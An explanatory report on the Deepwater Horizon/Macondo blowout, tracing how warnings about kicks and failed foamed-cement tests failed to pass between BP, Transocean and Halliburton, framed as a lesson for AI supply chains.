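# How safety information failed to pass between BP, Transocean and Halliburton before the Macondo blowout, and what this means for AI supply chains

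## The well, the companies on it, and the information each held

The Macondo blowout was an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a BP exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling and was closing up the well so the rig could leave. The cement at the bottom had failed to seal off the reservoir. BP and Transocean staff misread the test that should have exposed this, and oil and gas then flowed for almost an hour before the crew closed the valves on the seabed. By then gas was already rising toward the rig, where it ignited. Eleven people died. The other 115 evacuated, 17 of them seriously injured. The rig sank, and the well released a reported 4 million barrels of oil. These figures come from *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the Chemical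 Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

BP, Transocean and Halliburton each held warnings that the others lacked, did not understand or did not act on. Much of the evidence comes from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), which a team of lawyers wrote for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama. The team could not compel testimony, and Halliburton turned down many of its requests, so the record is thinner on Halliburton's side. AI products also come from chains of companies. One company trains a model, another deploys it, others supply the tools it uses, and each sees only part of what can go wrong.

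### Who did what

Oil companies once owned their rigs and employed the people on them, but economic pressure and the complexity of offshore equipment pushed the industry towards contractors. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the 126 people aboard the rig when Macondo blew out worked for 13 companies. Only seven worked for BP, while 79 worked for Transocean.

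BP was the operator, which meant it held the lease and directed the work. A federal inquiry later called it "ultimately responsible" for operations and safety on the rig (Los Angeles Times, *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds*, 2011). Its engineers on shore designed the well and specified in detail how the contractors should drill it. Two drilling engineers, Brian Morel and Mark Hafle, did much of the planning. John Guide, the wells team leader, was accountable for safety and operations on the rig. At sea, BP had two well site leaders, also called company men, who worked 12-hour shifts and made the important decisions on its behalf. On April 20 they were Donald Vidrine and Bob Kaluza. Kaluza had never been a well site leader on this rig before and was standing in for a man who had worked on it since 2001.

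Information also had to pass between groups within BP. At the start of April, the company had put its engineers and operations staff into separate reporting lines. After that, the lowest-level manager with authority over both was the head of drilling and completions for the whole Gulf of Mexico.

Transocean, the drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed its crew. BP paid $533,495 a day for the rig, and about $1 million a day including fuel and services. The driller ran the machinery and watched the well from a small cabin on the rig floor, and a toolpusher supervised him. On the evening of April 20, Dewey Revette was the driller and Jason Anderson was the toolpusher. Both died, which is one reason so much about the crew's reasoning remains uncertain.

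The contract between BP and Transocean left BP in control of the drilling fluid, the well's steel lining and the work to finish the well. Transocean had to maintain the equipment for controlling the well and use "all reasonable means to prevent fire and blowouts". In practice, responsibility was not clearly divided. Both companies had policies for managing risk, but the Chemical Safety Board found that neither took effective responsibility for making sure they were carried out at Macondo.

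Halliburton was a service contractor with two separate jobs. It designed and pumped the cement, and its lead cement specialist, Jesse Gagliano, had an office in BP's building near BP's engineers, so distance is a poor explanation for what BP did not learn about the cement. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling collected data from sensors on the rig and supplied mudloggers, technicians who watch that data for signs of trouble. Mudloggers could warn the driller but had no controls themselves. Among the other firms, M-I SWACO supplied the drilling fluid and the engineers who looked after it, and Weatherford made the one-way valves near the bottom of the well and the centralizers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole.

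### How a well stays closed

Oil and gas sit in the pores of rock under the weight of everything above them. In deep water their pressure often exceeds 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and a drilled hole gives them a way out. During drilling, the crew holds them back with mud, a dense engineered fluid pumped down the drill pipe and back up around it. If the mud's pressure is lower than that of the fluids in the rock, they flow into the well. If it is too high, the mud cracks the rock and drains away. Engineers have to choose a mud density that keeps its pressure between those limits, both of which change with depth.

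The pressure under a column of still fluid depends on its density and its height:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

The 0.052 only converts units. A column one inch square and one foot high holds 12 cubic inches, a US gallon holds 231, and 12 divided by 231 is 0.052.

BP's plan for April 20 called for the crew to replace mud of 14.0 pounds per gallon with seawater of 8.6, from the rig down to 8,367 feet below sea level. A column of mud that tall exerts a pressure of 0.052 × 14.0 × 8,367, or about 6,090 psi, and the same height of seawater exerts about 3,740 psi. The exchange removes 2,350 psi, the figure Morel sent to the rig that morning. The well was more than 18,300 feet deep, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). A full column of mud would exert roughly 13,300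 psi at the bottom, and the exchange would reduce that to roughly 11,000. The reservoir pressure lay between these two values, so the column stopped holding it back partway through the exchange.

Replacing heavy fluid with lighter fluid in this way is called displacement. A well is underbalanced when the fluid in it is at lower pressure than the oil and gas in the rock, so only barriers such as cement keep them out. An unwanted flow from the rock into the well is called a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout.

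Cement was the critical barrier at Macondo. After drilling the last stretch, the crew lowered a steel pipe called casing into the hole. Halliburton then pumped cement down the casing, out of the bottom and some way up the outside, where it should have hardened and sealed off the layers that held oil and gas. Nobody could see the cement under 13,000 feet of rock, so the crew had to rely on tests. On April 20 it ran three kinds of pressure test. Two raised the pressure inside parts of the well to see whether anything leaked out, but they could not test the cement at the bottom. Only the third kind, the negative pressure test, could do that. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and waits. If the pressure rises again or fluid comes out, something is leaking in.

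The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed more than five stories tall, was the backup if the cement failed. Some of its parts close around the drill pipe, and one pair of blades can cut through the pipe and seal the well. It has automatic triggers for emergencies such as a severed connection to the rig, but in ordinary use somebody must notice a kick and press a button. The steel rams then take 40 seconds to a minute to close. Delay is dangerous because gas expands as it rises: ten barrels at a depth of 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. Once gas has passed the preventer, it is in the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, and closing the valves below cannot stop it.

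The job on April 20 was temporary abandonment, which means securing a well so that the rig can remove its preventer and riser and leave, and a cheaper rig can later prepare the well for production. BP's plan had the crew remove the mud before setting a second cement plug higher up. The well would then be underbalanced, with the untried cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier inside it. The preventer was the backup, but it depended on the crew's ability to spot a kick. The rig's safety would therefore depend largely on what people knew about the cement and how quickly they noticed a flow.

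### What each company could see

Two data systems ran on the rig. Transocean's system, Hitec, fed the driller's main screens. Sperry's system, Sperry-Sun, drew on many of the same sensors and added its own for gas and for the flow of fluid out of the well. People on the rig could call up either. Only the Sperry-Sun data reached shore live, and it went to BP, BP's two partners in the well and Sperry's offices. Transocean's offices received no live data. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no sign that anyone on shore was watching for kicks.

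Live data was also only part of what a person on the well needed. Laboratory results, the reasons behind a plan and the lessons of accidents elsewhere travelled by email, by telephone or in meetings, when they travelled. Each group could find out some things for itself and had to hear the rest from somebody else:

| Group | Could see for itself | Depended on others to tell it |
| --- | --- | --- |
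| BP engineers on shore | The well design, the known risks of the cement job, live Sperry-Sun data | Cement test results (from Halliburton); odd readings on the rig (from the well site leaders) |
| BP well site leaders | Work on the rig, both data systems | Procedures, and how risky the cement job was (from BP's engineers) |
| Transocean rig crew | The rig's equipment and fluid tanks, both data systems | The plan and its risks (from BP); near misses on other rigs (from Transocean's offices) |
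| Transocean offices | Incident reports from other rigs in the fleet | What was happening in the well (from the rig crew) |
| Halliburton cementing staff | Laboratory results, computer models of the cement job | Conditions in the well and changes to its design (from BP) |
| Sperry mudloggers | Both data systems, camera pictures | When the crew switched tanks or rerouted fluid (from the rig crew) |

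The information in the right-hand column is ordinary. A deepwater well needs specialists, and specialists know things that their clients don't. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill accepted this and did not object to the use of contractors as such. It considered BP mainly responsible for getting facts to the people who needed them, because BP, as the operator, had designed the well and could best see how a decision about one part of it affected another.

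### Four ways for a warning to fail

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill included "ineffective communication and siloing of information" in its list of management failures. In this report, an information silo means that one group holds facts another group needs for a safety decision, and the second group does not get them in usable form. This can happen in several quite different ways, and at least four of them occurred at Macondo.

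A company may not pass on what it knows. Halliburton's laboratory got a poor test result for the cement in the week before the job and never sent it to BP. A duty to disclose helps, preferably with a stop built into the work so that nobody pumps cement until the operator has the result.

A warning can also fail because the sender gives it to the wrong people. Transocean wrote up a near miss on one of its North Sea rigs and sent the warning to its North Sea staff, but nobody on the Deepwater Horizon appears to have seen it. A duty to disclose would have changed little, since Transocean did share the lesson, but with too few people. It needed to find out which other crews did the same kind of work and check that they had read the warning.

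Sometimes information reaches the right people without an explanation of what it means. Halliburton sent BP one bad cement test result from February, but only as figures in a technical report with no pass mark and no summary. More reports like that would have made things worse, because the important number would have been harder to find. A pass mark beside the figure and a plain sentence about what the result implied for the job would have helped.

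People can also misjudge information they already have. During the negative pressure test, the men on the rig saw a reading of 1,400 psi where a sound well would have given zero, and they accepted an explanation that engineers have since rejected. They needed training, written limits set before the test, and a second opinion; faster delivery of the reading would not have helped. The commission's lawyers wanted crews to call shore after every such test, even those that seemed to go well, because a crew that has misread a result may see no reason to ask for help.

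Real cases do not always fit one of these categories. Halliburton failed to explain the February cement report, and BP's engineers never properly reviewed it. Each failure needs its own fix. One failure can also contribute to another. BP's engineers knew that the cement job was unusually risky but did not stress this to the men running the test. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought that such a warning might have led the men to take the strange reading more seriously. That is plausible, but Anderson and Revette died in the blowout and cannot be asked.

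It is hard to call a company's silence a failure without knowing whether it owed the information to another company, and the companies disagreed about who owed what. Halliburton has argued that its job was to pump the cement as the operator directed. The commission's lawyers had a good answer, which was that if the operator directs everything, the contractor has to give the operator all the information it needs to do so.

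## Earlier well-control warnings, December 2009 to April 2010

### The near miss on the Sedco 711

On December 23, 2009, Transocean's rig Sedco 711 was working for Shell on a well in the Bardolino field in the central North Sea. The crew had moved on from drilling to completion, which equips a well to produce oil. A valve deep in the well was the only barrier holding back the reservoir. According to OE Digital's *Sedco 711*, a sharply critical article in the offshore trade press, the valve had passed a pressure test from above and then a negative pressure test, which North Sea crews call an inflow test. The crew then began replacing the mud with seawater. Once the well was underbalanced, the valve failed, and oil and gas started up the well.

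The crew took too long to notice the kick. The most reliable way to spot one is to compare the fluid going into a well with the fluid coming out, but the crew was sending the returning mud to reserve tanks that it did not include in that comparison. The mudlogger, from the service contractor Schlumberger, saw extra fluid coming back and told the driller, who put it down to something other than a leak. The flow kept rising, but the mudlogger did not mention it again. Shell's investigators, whose report the Chemical Safety Board quotes, found that people on the rig and on shore had assumed the valve could not fail once it had passed its test. Despite clear signs of trouble, the crew looked for explanations at the surface, an approach Shell called "blinkered".

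Mud then shot out of the well and across the deck, and gas began to surround the rig. Some of the crew ran for the lifeboats while the drillers stopped the pumps and closed the blowout preventer, which worked. The gas did not ignite and nobody was hurt. Nearly a metric ton of oil-based mud went into the sea. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported that the incident caused Transocean 11.2 days of extra work and cost it more than 5 million pounds, while the Chemical Safety Board puts the cost at 5.2 million euros.

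Shell and Transocean each drew up corrective actions. Shell wanted written instructions for work in underbalanced wells, a clearer division of responsibility between itself and Transocean, and agreed points at which the rig would need support from shore. It also wanted Schlumberger to include the relevant parties when it assessed hazards. Several of these proposals would have been useful at Macondo. However, the Chemical Safety Board pointed out that neither company dealt with the exchange in which the mudlogger reported the kick and the driller explained it away, although Transocean had listed it among its own missed opportunities.

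### How far the lesson travelled

Transocean understood what had gone wrong. In March 2010 it prepared slides for a conference call about the incident, warning that "tested barriers can fail" and admitting that its well control manual did not properly cover displacement in an underbalanced well. On the last slide, it called for "high vigilance when reduced to one barrier underbalanced" and for crews to know the signs of a kick during operations other than drilling. This would have been good advice for the Deepwater Horizon crew on April 20, but only toolpushers working in the North Sea were on the call.

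At the end of March, Transocean had still not decided whether to tell anyone else. Its well operations manager in the Gulf of Mexico emailed colleagues in the North Sea that he was "still on the fence" about a written advisory, because he thought the manual might already be good enough. They replied that Shell expected a change to the manual, and that they could issue an advisory for the North Sea alone, but Shell would then ask what its rigs elsewhere were doing. In the messages that the Chemical Safety Board quotes, the argument for a wider advisory was that a customer would want one, and nobody asked which other Transocean crews would soon be replacing mud with seawater.

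Transocean issued the advisory on April 5. It announced a coming change to the manual, under which a crew displacing a well to a lighter fluid had to work out five things:

1. the volumes it would pump
2. the planned pumping rates
3. where the boundary between the two fluids would be at every moment
4. the "U-tube" pressures that would result at every moment
5. "most importantly", the point at which the well would become underbalanced

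The fourth item needs explaining. The drill pipe and the space around it meet at the bottom, like the two arms of a U. If one arm holds mud and the other holds seawater, the heavier column pushes on the lighter one, and a gauge at the top of the lighter arm shows the difference in pressure. For the exchange planned at Macondo, that difference is the 2,350 psi calculated earlier. A crew that has done these calculations beforehand knows roughly what each gauge should read at each stage and can recognise a wrong reading. It also knows when the mud will stop holding back the reservoir, which is when it most needs to watch the well.

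The advisory ended with a warning not to become complacent just because a reservoir had been "isolated and inflow tested". But Transocean had made the change only in the manual's section on completions. The Deepwater Horizon was about to replace mud with seawater in the same way, but as part of a temporary abandonment, and a driller who looked up the rules for that job would have had no reason to read about completions.

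Transocean also failed to get the advisory to the rigs. It emailed a copy to the general manager for North America, who was supposed to forward it to the rigs in the Gulf. He was on vacation and later testified that he never saw the email. The Chemical Safety Board reported that a review of his account and his stand-in's showed that neither man had forwarded it. Transocean had also posted the advisory on an online document system that the Deepwater Horizon crew could use, but the system notified only employees who had subscribed to alerts, so others would not have known to look for it.

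On April 14, six days before the blowout, Transocean issued a second, much fuller advisory describing the incident and its causes. Transocean explained that the crew had not considered a kick a realistic possibility after the valve passed its test, and that the routing of the mud had made the tank levels useless as a warning. One Transocean executive later said that reading the advisory would "increase the awareness of anybody in the drilling industry", but the company sent it only to the North Sea. It was titled "Loss of Well Control During Upper Completion", and Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf conceded to investigators that people involved in drilling might not read something with that title.

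Only staff in the region where the incident happened got the full story. Everyone else got a change to one section of a manual, prompted by an unnamed "well control event", with no mention of how close the rig had come to disaster. The Chemical Safety Board attributed this partly to Transocean's structure, in which regional units shared corporate policies but decided for themselves how to carry them out. It recommended that a named person track whether people act on a warning. It also cautioned against sending every notice to everyone, since people who get too many miss the urgent ones.

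BP had no better chance of hearing about the incident. Transocean did not tell BP, and although Shell reported the near miss to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, as the law required, neither Shell nor the regulator published the details. The regulator wrote to Shell about its responsibilities and accepted the corrective actions. OE Digital found no press coverage before August 2010. BP's engineers wrote the displacement plan for Macondo without having heard of the Sedco 711 incident, so even a Transocean crew that knew about it would have been following a plan that did not take it into account.

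### Whether the Deepwater Horizon crew was warned

Some press reports gave the opposite impression. Drawing on internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had reviewed, Fox News reported that the Deepwater Horizon's crew "was warned not to let down its guard" in the April 5 advisory. Fox News also reported that Transocean had held conference calls with managers aboard its fleet of nearly 150 rigs. Transocean told a British parliamentary committee in December 2010 that it had issued the April 5 advisory "to all Transocean installations".

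The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no evidence that anyone on the rig, or connected with it, had seen either advisory or known of the incident before the blowout. Its account is more convincing than the press story, which shows that Transocean wrote the memo, a point nobody disputes, but gives no evidence that the crew received it. The unforwarded email shows how Transocean could issue an advisory to every rig without the crews reading it. Transocean itself had said that neither the slides nor the advisory reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew, according to a passage of the commission's main report that OE Digital quotes.

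One of Transocean's two defences was that the incident was irrelevant: it happened during completion, in a different sea, and the barrier that failed was a mechanical valve rather than cement, as at Macondo. The commission's lawyers called these differences "cosmetic", and as far as the crew's job was concerned, they were right. Valves and cement fail for different reasons, which matters to someone designing a barrier, but a crew watching for a kick has the same job in either case. On both rigs the crew relied on one barrier, trusted it because it had passed a test, and removed the heavy mud in a way that made it hard to monitor the fluid coming back from the well.

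Transocean also argued that the crew did not need the advisory because it only restated good practice they already knew. The lawyers replied that there was no evidence the crew had carried out any of the five steps on April 20. They also had testimony from Paul Johnson, the Transocean manager responsible for the rig. When an examiner asked him whether he had known on April 20 that monitoring the displaced volume alone was inadequate, he answered, "No. I'm thinking hard and clear about this, no."

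Even so, the advisory might have achieved very little if the crew already knew the five steps and skipped them. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the Chemical Safety Board, made a similar argument. He called Transocean's policy of issuing advisories "clearly vacuous" because the company made no serious effort to check that crews followed them. In his view, delivering the memo to the Deepwater Horizon would have been only a start. The commission's lawyers were also cautious, and said only that events "may have unfolded differently". The Deepwater Horizon had a near miss of its own in March, which provides some evidence of how this crew responded to a warning that did reach it.

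### The March 8 kick at Macondo

On March 8, 2010, the rig was drilling at a depth of about 13,250 feet when fluid began to enter the well. The crew took about 30 minutes to recognise the kick. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, reporting the Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings in 2012, gives 33 minutes. The signs were a rising flow out of the well, a slow rise in the tank levels, more gas, and a fall in the effective density of the circulating mud. The crew then responded correctly by stopping the pumps, checking for flow and closing the well.

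By that time the well had gained 35 barrels. According to Transocean's own records, its crews caught 84 percent of kicks in 2009 before the gain reached 20 barrels, and the company considered any larger gain "less than ideal". The drill pipe also became stuck, and BP had to have it cut and drill a new path around it. The incident was expensive, and the well had already been causing trouble.

The men watching the well included driller Dewey Revette, assistant drillers Stephen Curtis and Donald Clark, and mudlogger Joseph Keith. All four had the same jobs on the night of the blowout. According to the federal investigation report published by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the US offshore safety regulator, ten of the eleven people on duty for the March kick were also on duty on April 20.

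John Guide, BP's wells team leader, told investigators that Transocean's rig managers had admitted to him that their people had "screwed up by not catching" the kick. Guide gave this account after the blowout, when BP and Transocean each had reason to blame the other. But the 30-minute delay is not in doubt. At the time, Guide thought the response was slow, told BP's well site leaders to "up their game", and spoke to Transocean and Sperry staff about tightening their monitoring.

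BP's rules required an investigation of every drilling incident and an entry in its company-wide reporting system, but neither happened. Guide was responsible for making sure the incident was investigated, but he later said he had not known that this kind of event had to be reported. He was also doing the job of his superior, Ian Little, who was away. Then Guide's father died, and while Guide was on leave an engineer named Brett Cocales took over his duties, including the investigation. Guide was meanwhile quarrelling with David Sims, who led BP's engineering team for the well. On March 13 Sims wrote to him that "we cannot fight about every decision". The task passed between people who were busy, absent or at odds, and nothing in this record suggests that BP was trying to hide the incident. BSEE's report lists the missing investigation as a possible contributing cause of the failure to detect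 the kick on April 20.

BP examined part of what had happened. A team of its in-house geological and engineering experts analysed the kick, and on March 18 BP sent a "lessons learned" document to its drilling and completions staff in the Gulf. Some of the advice was very good. BP told staff to discuss any change in the indicators, "no matter how subtle", and to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". It also called for better communication on the rig and with Houston, because before each kick people had either missed the early signs or not discussed them widely enough.

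Most of BP's analysis, though, was about geology, specifically how to tell from the data that rock pressure is changing as the drill goes deeper. The Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for not investigating why the crew had taken so long to react. Transocean's procedures called for a root cause analysis after every kick, but its report on this one said only that the rig had drilled into abnormal pressure, and it listed no corrective actions.

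Guide had wanted the extra attention prompted by the warnings to continue until the rig left the well, but he later conceded that it had lasted only until about the time of the negative pressure test on April 20. The commission's lawyers thought this was probably because BP had concentrated on monitoring during drilling and paid less attention to the work at the end of a well.

The March 8 episode gives some support to Hopkins's doubts about memos. The right people heard about their own mistake within days, from a manager who was angry about it, and six weeks later they missed another kick. But it also strengthens the case for sharing the lesson from Sedco 711, which dealt with the stage at which the crew's attention lapsed. The crew could have learned from March 8 that it was slow to notice a kick, and from the Sedco 711 incident in the North Sea that the danger can be greatest after the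 drilling is over and the barrier has passed its test. There is no sign that anyone working on Macondo had connected the two lessons.

Transocean was in the best position to do so because it had the reports on both incidents and on another from February 2009, when gas got past the blowout preventer on its rig M.G. Hulme, Jr. off West Africa before the crew noticed. The Chemical Safety Board observed that slow detection of kicks was a problem across Transocean's operations, not only on the Deepwater Horizon. A manager looking at one rig would have had trouble seeing that.

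### What the crew could not see, and what it feared to say

After the March kick, Guide asked Johnson how they could improve the crew's awareness of hazards. Johnson replied on March 18 that he had thought about it a lot and had asked people on the rig for ideas, but "none of us could come up with anything we are not already doing". He wrote that managers could tell the crew what the hazards were, but until people got used to spotting hazards themselves, "they are only following your lead". He suggested they might need a new perspective from someone outside the industry.

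In his thoughtful reply, Johnson recognised that a crew can follow instructions without learning to spot danger, and he was open about having no solution. Both companies therefore knew about the weakness five weeks before the blowout, and their managers were discussing it frankly. The exchange also shows why the failure to share the Sedco 711 lesson mattered. Johnson was asking for new ideas, and he did not need to look outside the industry or even his own company for them. That same month, Transocean was showing its North Sea toolpushers slides about a crew that had misread the signs of a kick, with advice on what to look for.

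Lloyd's Register, a risk-management firm, was studying Transocean's crews at the same time. Transocean had hired the firm to examine its safety culture in North America after what Transocean called "a series of serious accidents and near hits". The firm told Energy Voice, an energy news site, that it was hired in November 2009, which was before the Sedco 711 incident. In March 2010 its investigators visited four rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon. They concluded that "[rig crews] don't always know what they don't know", and that front-line workers probably believed they understood all the hazards when they did not. Johnson had described much the same problem to Guide.

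The investigators also asked about reporting. Energy Voice, relying on the New York Times, which had obtained the confidential findings, gives these figures:

| Finding | Share of workers |
| --- | --- |
| Feared reprisals for reporting problems, all four rigs | 43% |
| Feared reprisals for reporting problems, Deepwater Horizon | about 54% |
| Said that company officials typically investigated problems only to assign blame, all four rigs | nearly 40% |

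These numbers are second-hand, and the article omits the questions' wording and the number of people interviewed. They also concern reporting in general, and a worker who is afraid to complain about overdue maintenance might still speak up about a flowing well. No one has shown that fear kept anybody on the Deepwater Horizon quiet on April 20. Still, the figures bear on BP's advice of March 18, because it is hard to persuade people not to fear false alarms when about half of them expect to be punished for reporting a problem.

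## Halliburton's cement tests, February to April 2010

The Deepwater Horizon's crew would rely on the cement at the bottom of the well as a barrier. Halliburton's laboratory in Broussard, Louisiana, tested the planned cement for stability four times between February and April 2010. Three samples failed and the fourth was borderline. BP received only one of these results before the blowout. It was a failure, but nobody at BP seems to have recognised it as one.

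### Why BP and Halliburton chose foamed cement

The rock at the bottom of Macondo was weak. According to BSEE, about 3,000 barrels of mud leaked into it while the crew drilled the last section, even though the mud weighed at most 14.5 pounds per gallon. The crew needed mud of at least 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the fluids in another layer of the same section. BP stopped at 18,360 feet, short of the planned 20,200, because, as one of its staff wrote, "We had simply run out of drilling margin." Halliburton's base slurry, the wet cement before gas is added, weighed 16.7 pounds per gallon, and the engineers feared it would crack the rock and drain away.

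Foamed cement is lighter because the cementing crew injects nitrogen into the slurry while pumping it. The target at Macondo was 14.5 pounds per gallon. BP wanted the cement to fill about 1,000 feet of the gap between the casing and the rock. By the pressure formula given earlier, foam would therefore reduce the pressure at the bottom by about 0.052 × 2.2 × 1,000, or 115 psi. That is less than one percent of the total, but the well had almost no room for error. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014), which tried the civil claims over the spill, noted that foam is also better than ordinary cement at pushing mud out of the way, and that its bubbles help it resist gas while it hardens.

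Foamed cement has these advantages only if it is stable, which means the bubbles stay small, separate and evenly spread until the cement sets. If the bubbles merge, the hardened cement may be porous enough to let oil and gas through, and if they escape, the cement becomes denser than planned. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that experts had not settled exactly what unstable foam does deep in a well, but they agreed that nobody should pump it.

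Morel, the BP drilling engineer, apparently first suggested foamed cement for the last string of casing because it might be stronger over the life of the well. Gagliano, Halliburton's cement specialist, agreed, and the mud losses in early April strengthened the case for it. BP had little experience with foam at this depth, though Shell used it often. Another problem was that the drilling mud contained synthetic oil, which destroys most foams on contact. On March 8 BP's in-house cement expert, Erick Cunningham, warned Morel that this presented "some significant stability challenges".

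The ingredients made stability harder to achieve. The rig was carrying dry cement left over from an earlier BP well, Kodiak, and Halliburton recommended using it. BP, which had already paid for the cement and would have had to pay to dispose of it, agreed. But Halliburton had not designed the Kodiak blend for foaming, and it contained D-Air 3000, a defoamer, which breaks up bubbles. Halliburton's procedures advised against using D-Air 3000 in foamed cement. In December 2009, Gagliano had told Morel and Hafle that leftover cement on the previous rig "cannot be used when foaming because of the D-Air in the blend".

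Two months later he designed a foamed cement around a blend with the same additive. He included a surfactant, a soap-like chemical that stabilises bubbles, and an expert for the US government testified that enough surfactant can overcome a defoamer. The recipe might therefore have worked, but the expert said that it made testing especially important. The slurry also contained a retarder, which can weaken foam as well. Retarders delay setting to allow time to pump the cement into place.

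### How a foam stability test works

A technician mixes the base slurry with air in a sealed blender until the foam reaches the density planned for the well. The laboratory can then pour some of the foam into a measuring cylinder, leave it for two hours and look for large bubbles or layers. Alternatively, it can let the foam harden in a sealed plastic mould and measure the density at different heights. Halliburton used the second method, and in February it let each sample harden for 48 hours.

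Stable foam has the target density from top to bottom. If the bottom is much heavier than the top, bubbles have risen or solids have sunk. A sample that is too heavy throughout has lost gas evenly or never had enough, and comparing only the top with the bottom will not reveal this.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry body that publishes the procedure, lists five signs of unstable foam:

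- more than a trace of free fluid
- large bubbles on top of the sample
- an excessive gap at the top
- streaks, or a change from light to dark, between top and bottom
- large variations in density from top to bottom

API sets no numerical limit for any of them. A technician or engineer has to decide how large a "large" variation is, so a density figure is of limited use to a reader who does not know what the laboratory counts as a pass. Halliburton never told the commission's lawyers what its standard was. API's one firm recommendation is to redesign the slurry if the laboratory cannot get the foam down to the planned density.

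API's foam procedure also leaves out conditioning, the stirring of the warm base slurry before it is foamed. Laboratories condition ordinary cement to simulate its trip down the well. Several industry experts told the commission's lawyers that foam tests should not include this step, because rig crews normally add the nitrogen without first circulating the slurry. Halliburton conditioned its four samples for four different lengths of time and did not explain why.

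### The four results

The target density in every test was 14.5 pounds per gallon. The dates are approximate because the commission's lawyers had to work them out from laboratory documents.

| Test | Top density (target 14.5) | Bottom density (target 14.5) | Retarder, gallons per sack | Conditioning | Known before the job? | Sent to BP before the job? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
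| February 13 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.20 | None | Yes | No |
| February 17 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.20 | 2 hours (reported to BP as none) | Yes | Yes |
| April 13 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 0.08 | 1.5 hours | Yes | No |
| April 18 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.08 or 0.09 | 3 hours | Uncertain | No |

The commission's lawyers give two figures for the retarder in the April 18 test, 0.08 gallons per sack in their text and 0.09 in their table. The lower figure is probably right, because Halliburton (2010) put the amount at 8 gallons per 100 sacks in a press release defending its tests. The company also acknowledged that it ran no foam stability test on the 9-gallon mixture it pumped into the well. The most favourable of the four results therefore came from a recipe with slightly less retarder, which can destabilise foam, than the mixture used in the well.

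A simplified calculation shows how much gas the samples had lost. It ignores the weight of the gas, so that a gallon of foam weighs only as much as the slurry in it:

gas share by volume = 1 − (density of foam ÷ density of base slurry)

The planned foam was about 13 percent gas (1 − 14.5/16.7). The February 17 sample, at 15.9, held about 5 percent, and the April 18 sample, at 15.0, about 10 percent. For each gallon of slurry, the February 17 sample had only a third of the planned gas, and the April 18 sample had three quarters. The February 13 sample was heavier than the base slurry, so it had effectively no gas left, and its solids had probably sunk towards the bottom. The April 13 sample held about 6 percent gas at the top and 10 percent at the bottom, which is odd because bubbles rise. Gas may have escaped from the top, or the technicians may have made the sample badly, as Halliburton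 later maintained.

*JIT Macondo Well Testing* (2011), a set of laboratory tests by Oilfield Testing & Consulting for the federal investigators, used the same 13 percent figure. That figure applies only at ordinary pressure. At the bottom of the well, pressure above 13,000 psi compresses nitrogen until it is almost half as heavy as water, so its weight has to be counted. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council calculated that the foam needed 17.4 percent gas there to weigh 14.5 pounds per gallon. The pumping record is close to that. By BSEE's figures, about 39 barrels of slurry became about 48 barrels of foam, which works out at 18.5 percent gas. At the mixer on the rig, where the pressure was much lower, the same foam would have been about two-thirds gas.

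A laboratory test is only a rough guide to how foamed cement behaves in a well. Researchers later used CT scanners to examine foamed cement from field equipment and found that it did not look like foamed cement made in a laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Foamed Cement Helping to Ensure Safer Oil and Gas Operations*. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that experts have drawn on that work to help rewrite API's 25-year-old testing standards. In April 2010, this uncertainty was a good reason to test more, but it did not justify setting a failed test aside.

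### What BP received, and when

Halliburton had the February results for about three weeks before BP saw any of them. On March 8 Gagliano emailed BP his plan for cementing one of the casing strings and attached an official laboratory report. The report included the February 17 test but not the worse one from February 13. It also gave densities as specific gravity (density relative to water) instead of pounds per gallon. BP's engineers would have seen about 1.9 for both the top and bottom of the sample, against a target of about 1.74. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken the two matching numbers for a pass. Cunningham's warning to Morel about foam was also dated March 8.

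On April 1 Morel asked Halliburton to start testing cement for the final job. He wrote that it was "an important job" and that BP needed the data "well in advance". Gagliano replied that day that he had already run tests in February. He attached the report, which BP already had and which showed a failed result, and promised more tests once he had samples from the rig.

Gagliano apparently did not order the new tests until April 12. The laboratory finished the April 13 foam test around April 15, and on April 17 he sent BP two reports on mixtures with 0.08 and 0.09 gallons of retarder per sack. Neither report included the foam result, and he did not mention it in his email. The email was mostly about how long the cement would stay liquid, which mattered to BP because it planned to pump slowly to protect the rock. Morel chose the larger dose of retarder, accepting "the added risk of having issues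 with the nitrogen".

The sources disagree about who received that message. The commission's lawyers describe it as a reply to Gagliano, while BSEE and the court say Morel wrote it to Guide, BP's wells team leader. If it went to Gagliano, a BP engineer had raised the risk of unstable foam with him two days after the laboratory finished a test that pointed to that risk, and he still did not pass on the result.

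The laboratory began its last foam test at 2:15 a.m. on April 18. Halliburton at one point said publicly that the test took 48 hours. Oil & Gas Journal's *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job* quotes Tom Roth, who ran Halliburton's cementing business, describing it similarly. A 48-hour test would have ended at 2:15 a.m. on April 20, more than an hour and a half after the crew finished pumping the cement.

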